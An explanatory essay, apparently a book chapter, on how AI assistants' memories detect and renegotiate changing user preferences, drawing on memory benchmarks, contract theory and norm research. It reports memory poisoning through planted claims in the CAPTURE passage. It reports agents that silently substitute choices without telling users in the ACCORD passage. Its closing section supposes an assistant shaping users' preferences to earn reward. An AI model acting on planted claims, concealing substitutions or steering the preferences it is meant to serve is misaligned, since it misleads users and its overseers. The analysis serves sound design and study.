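People can correct a stored expectation only if they can find it. In 2025, OpenAI's help pages described two kinds of memory in ChatGPT. Saved memories were short notes that users could view and delete in the settings. ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations, which worked more like a collection of cases. Users could turn this off, but they had no similar list of what ChatGPT had learned from those conversations. Anthropic introduced memory for Claude that September, using something closer to a written profile. Users could read a summary of what Claude remembered and change it by telling Claude what to focus on or ignore. Each project had its own memory.

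Both designs let a user catch an obvious mistake, such as a note that she likes early meetings when she doesn't. But reading the list doesn't tell her which entry led to a particular draft, or whether any did. Even after the manager deletes the note about short emails to her boss, the assistant can draw the same conclusion again if she keeps the conversations in which she shortened those emails. OpenAI's help pages warned that deleting a conversation left any memory saved from it in place, so removing a detail completely meant deleting both.

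## Detecting that a preference has changed

The assistant has recorded that the manager prefers morning meetings. That was right in the autumn, but in March the assistant finds a sign that she wants afternoon meetings. This could be preference drift, a change over time in what a person wants, which makes earlier evidence misleading. But four other things can produce much the same sign.

| Explanation | How it might arise | What would support it | What to do with "prefers mornings" |
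|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | She now takes her son to school. | Her later choices go the same way. | Replace it |
| Passing mood | She slept badly and put a meeting off until three. | She returns to mornings the next week. | Keep it |
| Context | The client is in California. | She chooses afternoons only for that client. | Keep it and add an exception |
| Error in the original inference | Her colleagues had only ever offered her mornings. | She chooses afternoons whenever she has a free choice. | Delete it |
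| Planted content | A supplier's document states that she prefers afternoons. | The claim comes from someone else. | Keep it and ignore the claim |

The assistant can't tell from a single afternoon meeting which explanation is right. It will lose accurate information if it replaces the entry because of a bad night, and it will offer her the wrong slots for months if it keeps the entry after a lasting change.

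### A simple model of change

The Bayesian method for learning from the manager's edits assumed that her preferences stay the same. A model of change needs one more number, the chance that a preference flips in a given period. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that she prefers mornings, and there is a 2 percent chance each week that her preference flips, in either direction. If P is its confidence that she prefers mornings, a week without evidence changes P as follows:

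new P = 0.98 × P + 0.02 × (1 − P)

The first term covers the case where she preferred mornings and still does, and the second covers the case where she preferred afternoons and has switched to mornings. Confidence falls to 93 percent after one week and to about 80 percent after ten. It approaches 50 percent but never drops below it, because silence is not evidence that she likes afternoons.

She then picks an afternoon slot. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.2 if she still preferred mornings and 0.7 if she had switched. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the old preference and 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the new one, so confidence in the old preference is 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or about 53 percent. The assistant now has almost no reason to favour either preference, so asking her a short question is better than guessing. If it doesn't ask, a second afternoon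 choice soon afterwards would lower its confidence in the old preference to about 25 percent, while a morning choice would raise it to about 75 percent.

An assistant that assumed preferences never change would have stayed at 95 percent for the ten weeks and dropped only to 84 percent after the afternoon meeting, so it would have kept booking mornings.

The model allows for passing moods, because a person who prefers mornings still picks an afternoon one time in five. It also allows for an error in the original inference, which is part of the initial 5 percent. It does not cover a preference that depends on the client or a claim that someone else planted, so an assistant would need further hypotheses for those. The model also assumes that the manager's preferences are equally likely to change in any week, although they are more likely to change in a week when she changes jobs.

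### Life events that imply a change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) includes data on how often people's preferences change when they do something new. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. In each, they described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again in the following survey. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5 percent came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

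The share rises to 69.6 percent if a one-point move counts as a change and falls to 6.6 percent if ratings must move four points. The estimate also includes ratings that would have moved without any event, because people don't always give the same answer twice. About 87 percent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40.

Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how much an event should count. When an event came with a large change, 2.6 of the six preferences changed on average, so the chance that any given event changed a particular preference was around 8 percent. If the manager mentioned an event related to her working hours, the assistant's confidence that she prefers mornings should drop from 95 to about 88 percent, as much as it would over four ordinary weeks.

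Li and colleagues had language models write the benchmark's conversations, since real ones don't record when or why a preference changed. Each of the 360 simulated users has six months of conversation, averaging about 4,300 turns. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. She mentions her new job but not her new preference. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model being tested must choose among five replies. One suits her old preference, so choosing it suggests that the model has failed to update.

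All 25 models in the main test did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of all questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. This was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

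The tendency to choose the outdated reply when wrong was largely confined to one of three sets of conversations, each written by a different language model. That reply accounted for 38.2 percent of errors in the set by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7 and 24.6 percent in the other two. The overall excess therefore comes almost entirely from the o3 set, which contains less than a quarter of the questions. The gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences is small, but it appeared in all three sets.

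A follow-up test gives better evidence of why models fail. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations relevant to the preference. This did not help two newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 percent, compared with 28.5 percent with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0 percent, compared with 63.5 percent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models already had the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the event implied about the preference.

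People can usually tell how an event has changed a user's preference. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. At least two picked the intended one for 52 of 60 questions, and all three did for 42. But the annotators knew which preference to consider and which conversation to read, whereas an assistant has to notice on its own that a new job might affect how someone likes to discuss ideas.

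Searching the history didn't help either. Every search method lowered the accuracy of all five models the team tried it with. A keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would have. A question about whether to be respected or liked shares few words with an announcement of a promotion. Likewise, if the manager tells her assistant that her son has started school, a search for "meeting times" won't find that message.

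### Telling a change from a joke or a planted claim

An assistant that is quick to infer that a preference has changed will sometimes be wrong. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a memory system for this problem. When a new claim about the user arrives, the system can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to a particular context, replace it, or ask the user. It can also set the claim aside for up to 14 days, when it cannot influence any reply unless later evidence supports it.

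The main test used generated conversations with 96 synthetic users. It compared the full system with simpler ones, including a standard neural network trained on the same labelled examples.

| How the memory handles a new claim | Genuine changes it followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints it stored as changes | Planted claims it acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the most recent evidence | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
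| Replaces whatever the claim contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Accepts claims only from the user's own messages | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Standard network with the same training | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| Full system | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

The method that favoured recent evidence caught the most genuine changes, but it also acted on half the planted claims. Accepting only the user's own messages was safer but missed a quarter of the genuine changes. The standard network performed nearly as well as the full system, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples rather than from the more elaborate design.

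Hossain and colleagues also prove that no rule can avoid this trade-off if it considers only how long ago the user last confirmed a belief and where the new claim came from. For any particular source of planted claims:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − D

D measures how differently planted claims and genuine changes are distributed on those two features, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. When D is 0, the share of planted claims a rule accepts and the share of genuine changes it rejects add up to at least 100 percent, so no rule does better than accepting everything or rejecting everything. In a test with matched pairs, D was about 0.34, which put the minimum sum at about 66 percent. The rule that trusted only the user's own messages reached that minimum, accepting 21 percent of planted claims and rejecting 46 percent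 of genuine changes.

A better system has to ask the user or use more information, such as whether the user has switched back and forth before. When the full system could not ask, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of planted claims it acted on rose by 5 percentage points.

The option to limit a belief to a context mattered when users wanted different things in different settings, such as short answers in daily team meetings and detailed ones in design reviews. The full system chose that option in 71 percent of such cases, compared with 4 percent for the memory that replaces any belief a new claim contradicts. If the manager picks afternoons for her Californian client, that simpler memory would record that she no longer likes mornings at all.

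Most of the genuine changes the system missed were ones the user had only hinted at. About half the planted claims it acted on were in text by someone else that the user had pasted into the conversation. Another 21 percent repeatedly asserted a small shift, which is very hard to distinguish from a real, gradual change in taste. When attackers tailored their wording to the system, it acted on 24.7 percent of planted claims and was no longer clearly more secure than the rule that trusts only the user's messages.

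Part of the evidence comes from forty people who had four to six sessions with an ordinary assistant over two to three weeks. After each session, they labelled every preference that the software had extracted from their conversation as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. Hossain and colleagues then replayed these histories to the competing systems, inserting claims that the participants never saw. The full system's replies beat those of a model without memory in 67.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 63.0 percent for the memory that replaces contradicted beliefs and 60.5 percent for the one that favours recent evidence.

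The advantage was smaller with real conversations, but it didn't vanish. Two or three weeks is a short time to observe a lasting change, and participants could not label preferences that the software had missed. Whenever a system asked a question during the replay, it received the participant's label as the answer, so the replay didn't include the careless answers a busy manager might give.

Hossain and colleagues also ran their system on HorizonBench, which has no planted false claims. It revised beliefs correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the memory that favours recent evidence. Much of the extra caution thus helps only when some of the claims are false. These percentages are not comparable with the benchmark's own accuracy scores, which use a different measure.

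### Which memory designs keep up

An assistant can reread the user's whole history for every task, keep notes and revise them, or store many small facts and search for the relevant ones. No design has done best in every comparison so far.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started from more than a million records of what real people liked, saved and skipped on social media over 30 days, and used GPT-5.5 to write the personas, posts and messages. To protect privacy, an earlier dataset had pooled the records of about ten similar users at a time and drawn each test user's history from the pool. Each of the 200 histories therefore mixes several people's records, and an apparent change of taste could come from moving between two people's records.

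The researchers had to infer which preferences were real, and they required far more evidence for a lasting preference than for a short-term interest. An explicit action, such as a like, counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching to the end, counted for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term interest needed three.

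On questions asked after a preference had changed or expired, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 percent with notes that it kept revising, 73.1 percent with the full history, and 56.9 percent with Mem0, a commercial product that stores facts and searches them. The order reversed when it had to rank posts before and after a short-term interest, such as a trip, had ended: it scored 57.7 percent with Mem0, 56.4 percent with the full history, and 46.2 percent with notes. Gemini 3.5 Flash also did better with notes than with the full history on the first task and worse on the second. Notes may record that someone's taste has changed but lose the date an interest was due to end, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

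On the questions about changed preferences, GPT-5.5 processed about 413,000 tokens per question when given the full history and under 5,000 when given notes.

In HorizonBench, by contrast, using notes lowered accuracy. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were instructed to take notes on the relevant conversations and record any changed preference and the reason for it. They answered 21.5 and 42.0 percent of questions correctly from the notes, compared with 27.0 and 58.0 percent from the conversations themselves. A model that doesn't infer that a promotion, for example, has changed what a user wants is unlikely to record the change. Notes may have worked better in PersonaMem-v3 because it gives more repeated evidence of what the user wants now.

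In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. They invented all 56 users and their interaction histories. Some preferences appeared, disappeared or shifted between tasks, and the agent had to notice these changes from orders, searches and conversations.

| Model | Full history | Notes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
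| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

The six best configurations all did worse with either kind of memory than with the full history, while many weaker models did better with notes. Stronger models are probably better at finding what matters in a long record, so they lose more when a summary omits something. These scores cover whole tasks and don't isolate the effect of changed preferences. Even when Chen and colleagues gave Claude models the user's true current preferences, the models completed only 51.2 percent of tasks, so much of the failure had causes other than losing track of preferences.

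The agents were also poor at asking questions. Claude models averaged 27.4 percent on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and find it, compared with 46.0 percent on other personalised tasks. Under the change model, an agent should ask a question when confidence is near 53 percent, but it may not recognise that it has reached that point.

Some benchmarks test how models handle outdated memories. As Li and colleagues describe it, *STALE* separately tests whether a model recognises that an earlier fact no longer holds, whether it resists a question that assumes the fact is still true, and whether it acts on the new situation. For example, if the manager asks out of habit, "Which morning is best for the supplier?", a good assistant would mention that she has been choosing afternoons. *Memora*, which covers histories of up to three months, lowers a model's score for relying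 on obsolete memories.

### How fast to forget

The chance of a flip in the change model determines how quickly old evidence loses weight. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea of the manager's preference. She has one morning meeting a week for 50 weeks, then switches to one afternoon meeting a week. With the same probabilities as before, how quickly the assistant detects the switch depends heavily on how often it assumes preferences flip.

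| Weekly chance of a flip that the assistant assumes | Confidence in mornings after 50 weeks | Afternoon meetings before it favours afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost 100% | 40 |
| 2% | 99% | 3 |
| 20% | 88% | 1 |

An assistant that assumes a preference never changes would take most of a year to recognize that it had. One that assumes a 20 percent chance of change would drop a preference for mornings after a single afternoon meeting. Since a person who prefers mornings still picks an afternoon one week in five, this assistant would wrongly drop the preference about ten times a year.

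No single decay rate suits everything the assistant stores. Hossain and colleagues multiply confidence in a belief by exp(−rate × days since the last supporting evidence), with rates of 0.01 for stable traits, 0.1 for preferences tied to a context and 0.5 for passing goals. After nine days without new evidence, these beliefs keep 91, 41 and 1 percent of their weight, respectively. When the researchers let the system learn the rates, all three moved towards 0.08, and the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.1 points.

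Asking the manager how long a preference will last may not help much, because people tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. She would probably say that she will still want mornings next year. Li and colleagues cite work on this tendency, called projection bias, by the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin.

A limit on authority should not fade at any of these rates. The manager has told the assistant not to send any reply to a client until she has seen it. If the assistant obeys, she has no reason to repeat the rule, so the record contains no new evidence for it. At even the slowest rate, the rule would lose 90 percent of its weight in about 230 days, though she had never changed her mind. Hossain and colleagues keep their system's safety threshold outside its memory so that no stored belief can lower it, and a designer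 could protect a user's limits the same way.

A mistake about a taste also has different consequences from a mistake about a limit. If the assistant keeps assuming that the manager prefers mornings after she has stopped, she has to move a few meetings. She has to do the same if it drops the assumption too soon, so the assistant can follow whichever preference is more likely. Dropping a limit too soon does far more harm than keeping it too long, so if the assistant comes to think that she would no longer mind, it should ask her whether the limit still stands.

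Permissions should expire easily. If a user let the assistant answer one client by itself while she was on holiday in August, it should no longer be doing so in October, even if she never told it to stop.

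## How a person and a system renegotiate an expectation

In March, the assistant notices that the manager has begun to choose afternoon meetings. It could replace "prefers mornings" with "prefers afternoons" without telling her. She gets the slots she wants if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, her mornings empty out and she doesn't know why, because she thinks the old preference still applies. In a renegotiation, the assistant tells her that it is reconsidering the preference, and they agree on which one it will follow.

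Silent updates are fine for minor preferences. Few people want a message saying that their assistant has switched from "Regards" to "Best wishes", and a list of recent changes is enough for those who do. The manager needs to take part in the update when she relies on the old expectation or when a wrong change would be hard to undo, and always when the update would give the assistant more authority.

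### The steps

Suppose the manager has given two standing instructions: no reply goes to a client until she has seen it, and clients should hear back the same day. She then travels to Japan for two weeks. In the first three days, seven clients wait overnight because she is asleep when they write. She and the system could renegotiate as follows.

1. Trigger. Two of her expectations now conflict. Other triggers are impossibility (no meeting room is free before noon), new information (her son has started school) and a complaint, from her or from a client who waited.
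2. Naming the old expectation. The assistant reminds her that she asked to see every reply to a client. Otherwise she might approve a new arrangement without remembering the rule it changes.
3. Proposal. It offers to send a two-line acknowledgement by itself, saying when she will answer. This is easier to judge than an open question about client mail.
4. Agreement. She accepts, except for one client who hates automatic replies. If she had not answered, the old rule would have stood.
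5. Scope and duration. The permission covers acknowledgements only, and it ends when she flies home.
6. Record. The assistant stores her words, the date and the limits, and notes that the old rule still governs every other reply.
7. A way back. She can cancel the arrangement with one instruction. The assistant also lists the acknowledgements it has sent, because cancelling won't unsend them and she may want to check how they read.

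This takes one message from the assistant and one from her. If a client writes during her next trip, the assistant can see from the record that the permission has ended and ask whether she wants to renew it.

### Renegotiation between people

In the usual economic theory of incomplete contracts, a buyer and a seller wait until they know more and then bargain to the outcome that is best for them jointly. But foreseeing this bargaining can discourage them from investing beforehand. Suppose a seller could spend 60 on a machine that makes its parts worth 100 more to one particular buyer. Once the seller has bought the machine, the buyer can bargain for half of the gain, which leaves the seller with 50 after spending 60. The seller therefore doesn't buy the machine, although buying it would have left the two of them 40 better off together. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

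In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) doubt that such bargaining always ends as well as the theory assumes. They distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which it can't. For example, a court can establish whether a wedding caterer delivered food, but not whether she took care with the cake. People perform within the spirit of a contract when they feel they are getting what it entitles them to. When they don't feel that way, they hold something back, which Hart and Moore call shading.

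In their model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party's aggrievement is the difference between that outcome and the one he gets. The buyer then ends up with:

buyer's net payoff = buyer's payoff from the deal − θ × seller's aggrievement

The same formula, with the roles swapped, gives the seller's net payoff. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly people retaliate. Suppose a contract leaves the price open between 80 and 120, and the parties settle on 100. Each is 20 short of the best price the contract allowed. If θ is 0.5, each party's shading costs the other 10, for a total loss of 20. The total would be the same at any other price in the range. At 110, for example, the buyer is 30 short and the seller 10, so they lose 20 between them.

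A contract with a fixed price of 100 avoids this loss, because neither party could have hoped for anything better. But the price can't adjust, so if the seller's cost rises to 115, he will refuse to deliver, even if the goods are worth 150 to the buyer. Hart and Moore conclude that contracts should fix the points on which interests conflict most, such as price, and can leave others open. An ordinary job contract does this by setting the wage and letting the employer choose the tasks.

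They admitted that their assumptions about behaviour were strong and had no direct experimental support. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) then tested them in a paper with the same main title, *Contracts as Reference Points*. In each session, 14 buyers and 14 sellers traded for 15 rounds, in groups that changed every round. A buyer chose either a rigid contract with one price or a flexible one with a range of prices, and two sellers competed for it in an auction. The seller's cost was then set at either 20 (with a probability of 80 percent) or 80. If the contract was flexible, the buyer next picked a price from the range. The seller then chose the quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to produce and lowered the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100, so a seller who chose it was paying to hurt the buyer.

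Sellers shaded considerably under flexible contracts, depending on the price, and almost never under rigid ones. Buyers with flexible contracts also paid significantly higher prices when costs were low. With these costs and values, the rigid contract earned buyers more, although it ruled out trade when costs were high. If people cared only about money, no seller would shade, and the flexible contract would be better because it allows trade even when costs are high. Shading fell when the researchers narrowed the range of prices.

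The effect depended on how the parties arrived at the terms. When Fehr and colleagues removed the competition between sellers, significant shading appeared under rigid contracts too. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, they again find that a contract no longer serves as a reference point when the parties set its terms without competition. People seem to resent a harsh price unless a market produced it.

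These buyers were using discretion the contract already gave them, which is slightly different from renegotiating it. In a later experiment, published in 2015, the three economists also allowed informal agreements and renegotiation, and the basic pattern held.

The legal scholar Ian Macneil argued that most important contracts are relationships, such as employment, in which the parties never settle all the terms at once and keep adjusting them for years. Standards such as flexibility and a concern for preserving the relationship govern these adjustments. He thought theories of contract had wrongly treated a one-off purchase as typical, such as buying petrol from a station the driver will never visit again. On Macneil's view, renegotiation is part of carrying out a contract, and it would be unusual for a manager and an assistant never to revise anything.

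Employees also have expectations that are not written in any contract. The psychologist Denise Rousseau used the term "psychological contract" for an employee's beliefs about what employee and employer owe each other. The employer may not share these beliefs or even know about them. For example, someone who has worked late for three years may believe that the firm owes her a promotion. Sandra Robinson and Rousseau surveyed 128 management graduates, and just over half said their employer had at some point broken such an obligation.

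### What carries over to software

Rousseau's idea applies most easily to a person and a system, because it requires only one party to have beliefs. Suppose the assistant has warned the manager before sending each message to her boss since January. Nobody promised this, but by April she relies on it. If the assistant stops without telling her because she always approves the messages, she will feel that it has let her down. This is a good reason to renegotiate the expectation even when a silent update would be accurate.

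The hold-up problem requires someone who has made an investment and fears losing the return. Here that is the manager, who has spent months correcting the assistant's drafts. The assistant gives up nothing to learn her habits, so it has no investment to protect. If the developer doubles the price, she must pay it or start again with another product, unless she can transfer what the assistant has learned to the new one. The conflict of interest that economists describe therefore remains, but between the user and the company.

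In Hart and Moore's model, either party may feel aggrieved and respond by shading, which means performing less well than it could. An assistant with no interests would have no reason to shade, but the manager can still be aggrieved. If she told the assistant to "use your judgement with suppliers", she may feel entitled to whatever judgement she would have made. In the model, people relieve this feeling by hurting the other party. She can't hurt an assistant that has no interests, so she may stop correcting its drafts or stop using it.

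That favors precise agreements about whatever she cares about most, but the experiments support this only weakly. Precise terms prevented shading when competition had set those terms, and no market sets the terms between a user and her assistant. Macneil's standards also depend on both sides having something to lose if the relationship ends.

### Tests of agents that have to negotiate

*ACCORD*, a benchmark published in August 2026, tests whether agents can handle preferences that come up or change during a task. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, with a language model playing the user. The agent has to handle four kinds of preference. The last two columns give the average scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, on a scale where 1 means full satisfaction.

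| Kind of preference | Example | What the agent should do | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | The user needs a certain shoe size but hasn't said so. | Ask | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | She wants a non-GMO protein powder but could live without it. | Find out where she is flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | She wants a business-class upgrade for under $150, and none exists. She would pay $200. | Tell her and agree on an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
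| Triggered | She wants carbon-fibre plates in her running shoes once she learns that they exist. | Mention the feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in at most 29.1 percent of shopping scenarios and 21.0 percent of travel scenarios. This measure is strict because an average travel scenario contains about eleven preferences. An agent with a 95 percent chance of satisfying each of eleven preferences would satisfy them all 57 percent of the time.

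Triggered preferences were the hardest type for all models in shopping, where none scored above 0.30 on them. *ACCORD* describes the same pattern in travel, but under ordinary prompting three of the five models scored lower there on unachievable preferences, one only slightly. Scores for soft preferences are high partly because a model still gets some credit when it misses one.

Unachievable preferences come closest to renegotiation. The simulated user reveals what she would accept instead only after the agent discovers that something is impossible and tells her. But the score depends only on the final purchase or booking, so an agent that silently picks an acceptable substitute gets the same full marks as one that asked. This seems to happen often. With ordinary prompting, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed shopping runs, yet it averaged 0.67 on unachievable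 preferences. A manager might be content with the substitute and still object to not being told about it.

Prompting the agent to declare, before each step, whether it had an uncertainty to raise with the user did not consistently help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined score for finishing the task and satisfying preferences rose from 0.711 to 0.715 in shopping and from 0.810 to 0.816 in travel, although the model sent many more messages. Weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95.7 percent of travel tasks without the prompt and 22.5 percent with it.

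All five models came out in 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are little evidence of how the best current agents perform. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each scenario was run once or three times, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points. The fault in the scoring doesn't depend on the model, so a newer agent could score much higher without ever telling a user that her first choice was unavailable.

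### How people correct a system in use

For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who use language models in their work to keep a diary for two weeks. The participants noted each time a response didn't fit, what they did about it and how it ended. They then discussed the entries in four workshops of about three hours.

Many entries concerned errors, such as invented sources, and others concerned expectations that the participants had not stated. One participant asked for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. Another was annoyed that ChatGPT kept calling its code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work. The participants rarely put their values into words at the time. They noticed a value, such as drawing on more than one country's history, only when a response violated it.

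They usually tried to fix the problem by writing a more exact prompt, sometimes with examples and once in an angry tone. One opened a new session so that earlier prompts would not affect the answer. Others gave up on the task or did not want to learn prompting techniques, and some groups considered not using the model a legitimate response.

These repairs end before completing the seven steps. The user notices a breach and says what she wants, and the model complies or doesn't. One participant spent longer prompting for a figure than drawing it would have taken. The user and the model don't settle whether the correction applies to the next task, and the correction often isn't recorded. Starting a new session removes a misunderstanding, but it also erases every correction the user has made unless the product has a memory.

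The workshop participants suggested tools that would fill some of these gaps, including a way to rewind a conversation to the point where it went wrong. Arzberger and colleagues warn that constant negotiation makes work for users who may not have the time or desire for it. They suggest inviting negotiation only when it matters, such as when stakes are high. Their sample was small and came from their own academic networks, so it shows what can happen more than how often it does.

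*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a user's corrections. It organises a university seminar by email, inviting speakers, following up with those who don't answer and assigning dates. A panel lists the system's rules in plain English, such as when to stop following up, and highlights the rule behind each step the system proposes. When a speaker's reply falls outside the rules, the system stops and asks the organiser. In one example, a professor wants to speak over Zoom. The organiser types "Zoom is allowed", and the system adds a rule so that it won't have to ask again.

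This example covers most of the steps. The unexpected reply triggers the renegotiation, the organiser's answer settles it, the panel records the rule, and she can edit or delete it later. The system is weakest at judging scope. In another example, the organiser says she would prefer one professor to come in person because the audience may be large. The system turns this into a rule that remote talks are not preferred, which drops her reason and extends her answer to speakers with small audiences. Asking "for everyone, or just for large talks?" would prevent this.

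The system also learns from edits without asking. It summarises each change to a plan or an email and uses the summaries in later planning. It therefore renegotiates rules openly but updates style preferences silently, which seems sensible as long as no edit can expand what the system is allowed to do.

Ten participants, all daily users of generative AI, used the system to schedule simulated speakers on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and their comfort with letting it draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. Their comfort with letting it send clarification emails without confirmation did not change significantly. One participant explained that the plan or the rules usually don't cover these. Participants became more willing to delegate what they had already seen the system do, but stayed cautious about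 letting it resolve unclear matters on its own.

Several participants valued the interruptions. One said flagging problems was among the system's most important features because it meant the system wouldn't "just execute something random". In a separate test on 100 messages, the system correctly judged whether a reply fell outside its rules 93 percent of the time when it could see the rules, compared with 79 percent when it had neither the rules nor any examples. Even with the rules, it would still miss some exceptions or ask needlessly.

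The study had no comparison group, so familiarity may explain the growing comfort. Two organisers also used the system for three real events, over periods of 4 to 12 days. They kept the right to approve every action, so the deployments can't show what happens when people let the system act without their approval. One organiser found that real speakers raised problems her rehearsals had not, and went back to the simulation to revise her rules.

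### Expectations that involve other people

So far the manager could agree to every change by herself. She can't change a norm alone, because other people uphold it too, and some norms protect particular people. Suppose she tells the assistant to forward client threads to suppliers whole instead of summarising them. She can give up her own preference for summaries, but one thread contains prices that a client sent her in confidence, and only the client can release her from that confidence.

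| What she wants to change | Who has to agree | What the assistant can do if only she asks |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference for morning meetings | She does | Change it |
| The office custom of copying in account leads | The colleagues who keep to it | Leave them out of a message if she says so, mention that they may mind, and go on treating the custom as in force |
| The confidentiality of a client's prices | The client | Decline to forward them and offer to ask the client |

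An assistant that stored all three as her preferences would change all three when she asked, which is a practical reason to record whose expectation each entry is. The assistant needn't police her, since she answers to her colleagues for her manners and may have good reasons for skipping a custom. But if it let her waive a client's rights, it would be treating her permission as if it were his.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) consider how an organisation might revise its norms when many members act through AI agents. They treat each person and her agent as a pair, with the person accountable for what the agent does. The organisation is in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values. When they no longer fit, the organisation can revise a norm or members can reconsider their values.

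The paper sketches a procedure for revising norms. Software would first monitor for signs that a norm fits poorly, such as repeated violations, complaints and a loss of trust, since a single violation may mean nothing. It would then generate possible revisions, and the organisation would choose among them through a fair process that those affected can see. In the manager's office, the assistants might find that half the staff have stopped copying in account leads. They could tell the account leads, who might reply that they only need to see messages about prices.

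Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that members test norms deliberately, through small violations with a stated reason. Many customs change this way between people, but it is riskier with software. An employee who drops a greeting annoys one colleague, while a popular assistant that drops greetings for all its users changes the custom before anybody can object. An assistant should run such tests only with its user's permission, and someone would have to monitor the combined effect of thousands of copies.

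The paper reports no experiments. Most of the norms it covers are written down by an organisation, as in guidelines and contracts, so somebody has the power to amend them, which nobody has for an unwritten norm such as how warm an email to a superior should be.

### Whether talk can change an implicit norm

A person and a system renegotiate an expectation by talking, but Leibo and colleagues hold that only repetition changes implicit norms. Ajmeri and colleagues allow for both, since they want deliberation about norms but also expect that repeated exposure to a new norm can change people's values. Neither paper tests whether talk can change implicit norms.

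A change in Swedish manners suggests how the two might work together. Swedes used to address superiors by title and avoided the informal "du". In 1967, Bror Rexed, the new head of the national medical board, told his staff that he would call everyone "du", and popular accounts date the change to his speech. Usage was already shifting, so the speech wasn't the only cause. But employees all learned from it at once that the person most likely to object to "du" would not. They would have taken much longer to learn this from repeated use alone.

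Talking can therefore remove the disapproval that upholds a norm, at least when the people who would disapprove do the talking. It probably can't make the new behaviour feel natural. Some of Rexed's staff must have found "du" uncomfortable for months, whatever he had said. To separate the two effects, an experiment could have one team discuss dropping greetings from internal email while another simply starts receiving messages without them. After a month, both teams would rate how rude such a message seems.

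If the manager wants her emails to her boss to be warmer, she could ask him whether he minds, and if he says no, the assistant can change the tone at once. If asking would be awkward, the assistant could make the next few drafts slightly warmer, with her approval, and tell her whether his replies change too.

A conversation alone doesn't change the assistant's default behavior either. The assistant may become formal again unless the agreed tone stays in its prompt or memory, so the record has to remain there for as long as she wants that tone, even after she no longer thinks of it as a change.

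## When the system changes the preferences it is learning

A manager who renegotiates a rule with her assistant makes the final decision, but months of the assistant's drafts, questions and suggestions may have influenced what she decides. Suppose its developer trains it to reduce how much users edit its drafts. The assistant could learn to write the way she likes, or it could keep sending bland drafts until she stops minding them. The second might be easier because the same drafts would work for every user. In both cases she edits less, so the developer would count both as success.

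A system can change the preferences it is learning without anyone intending it to. If it is rewarded for satisfying preferences and can also affect them, it may get more reward by making them easier to satisfy than by serving them.

### Rewards that change with the system's actions

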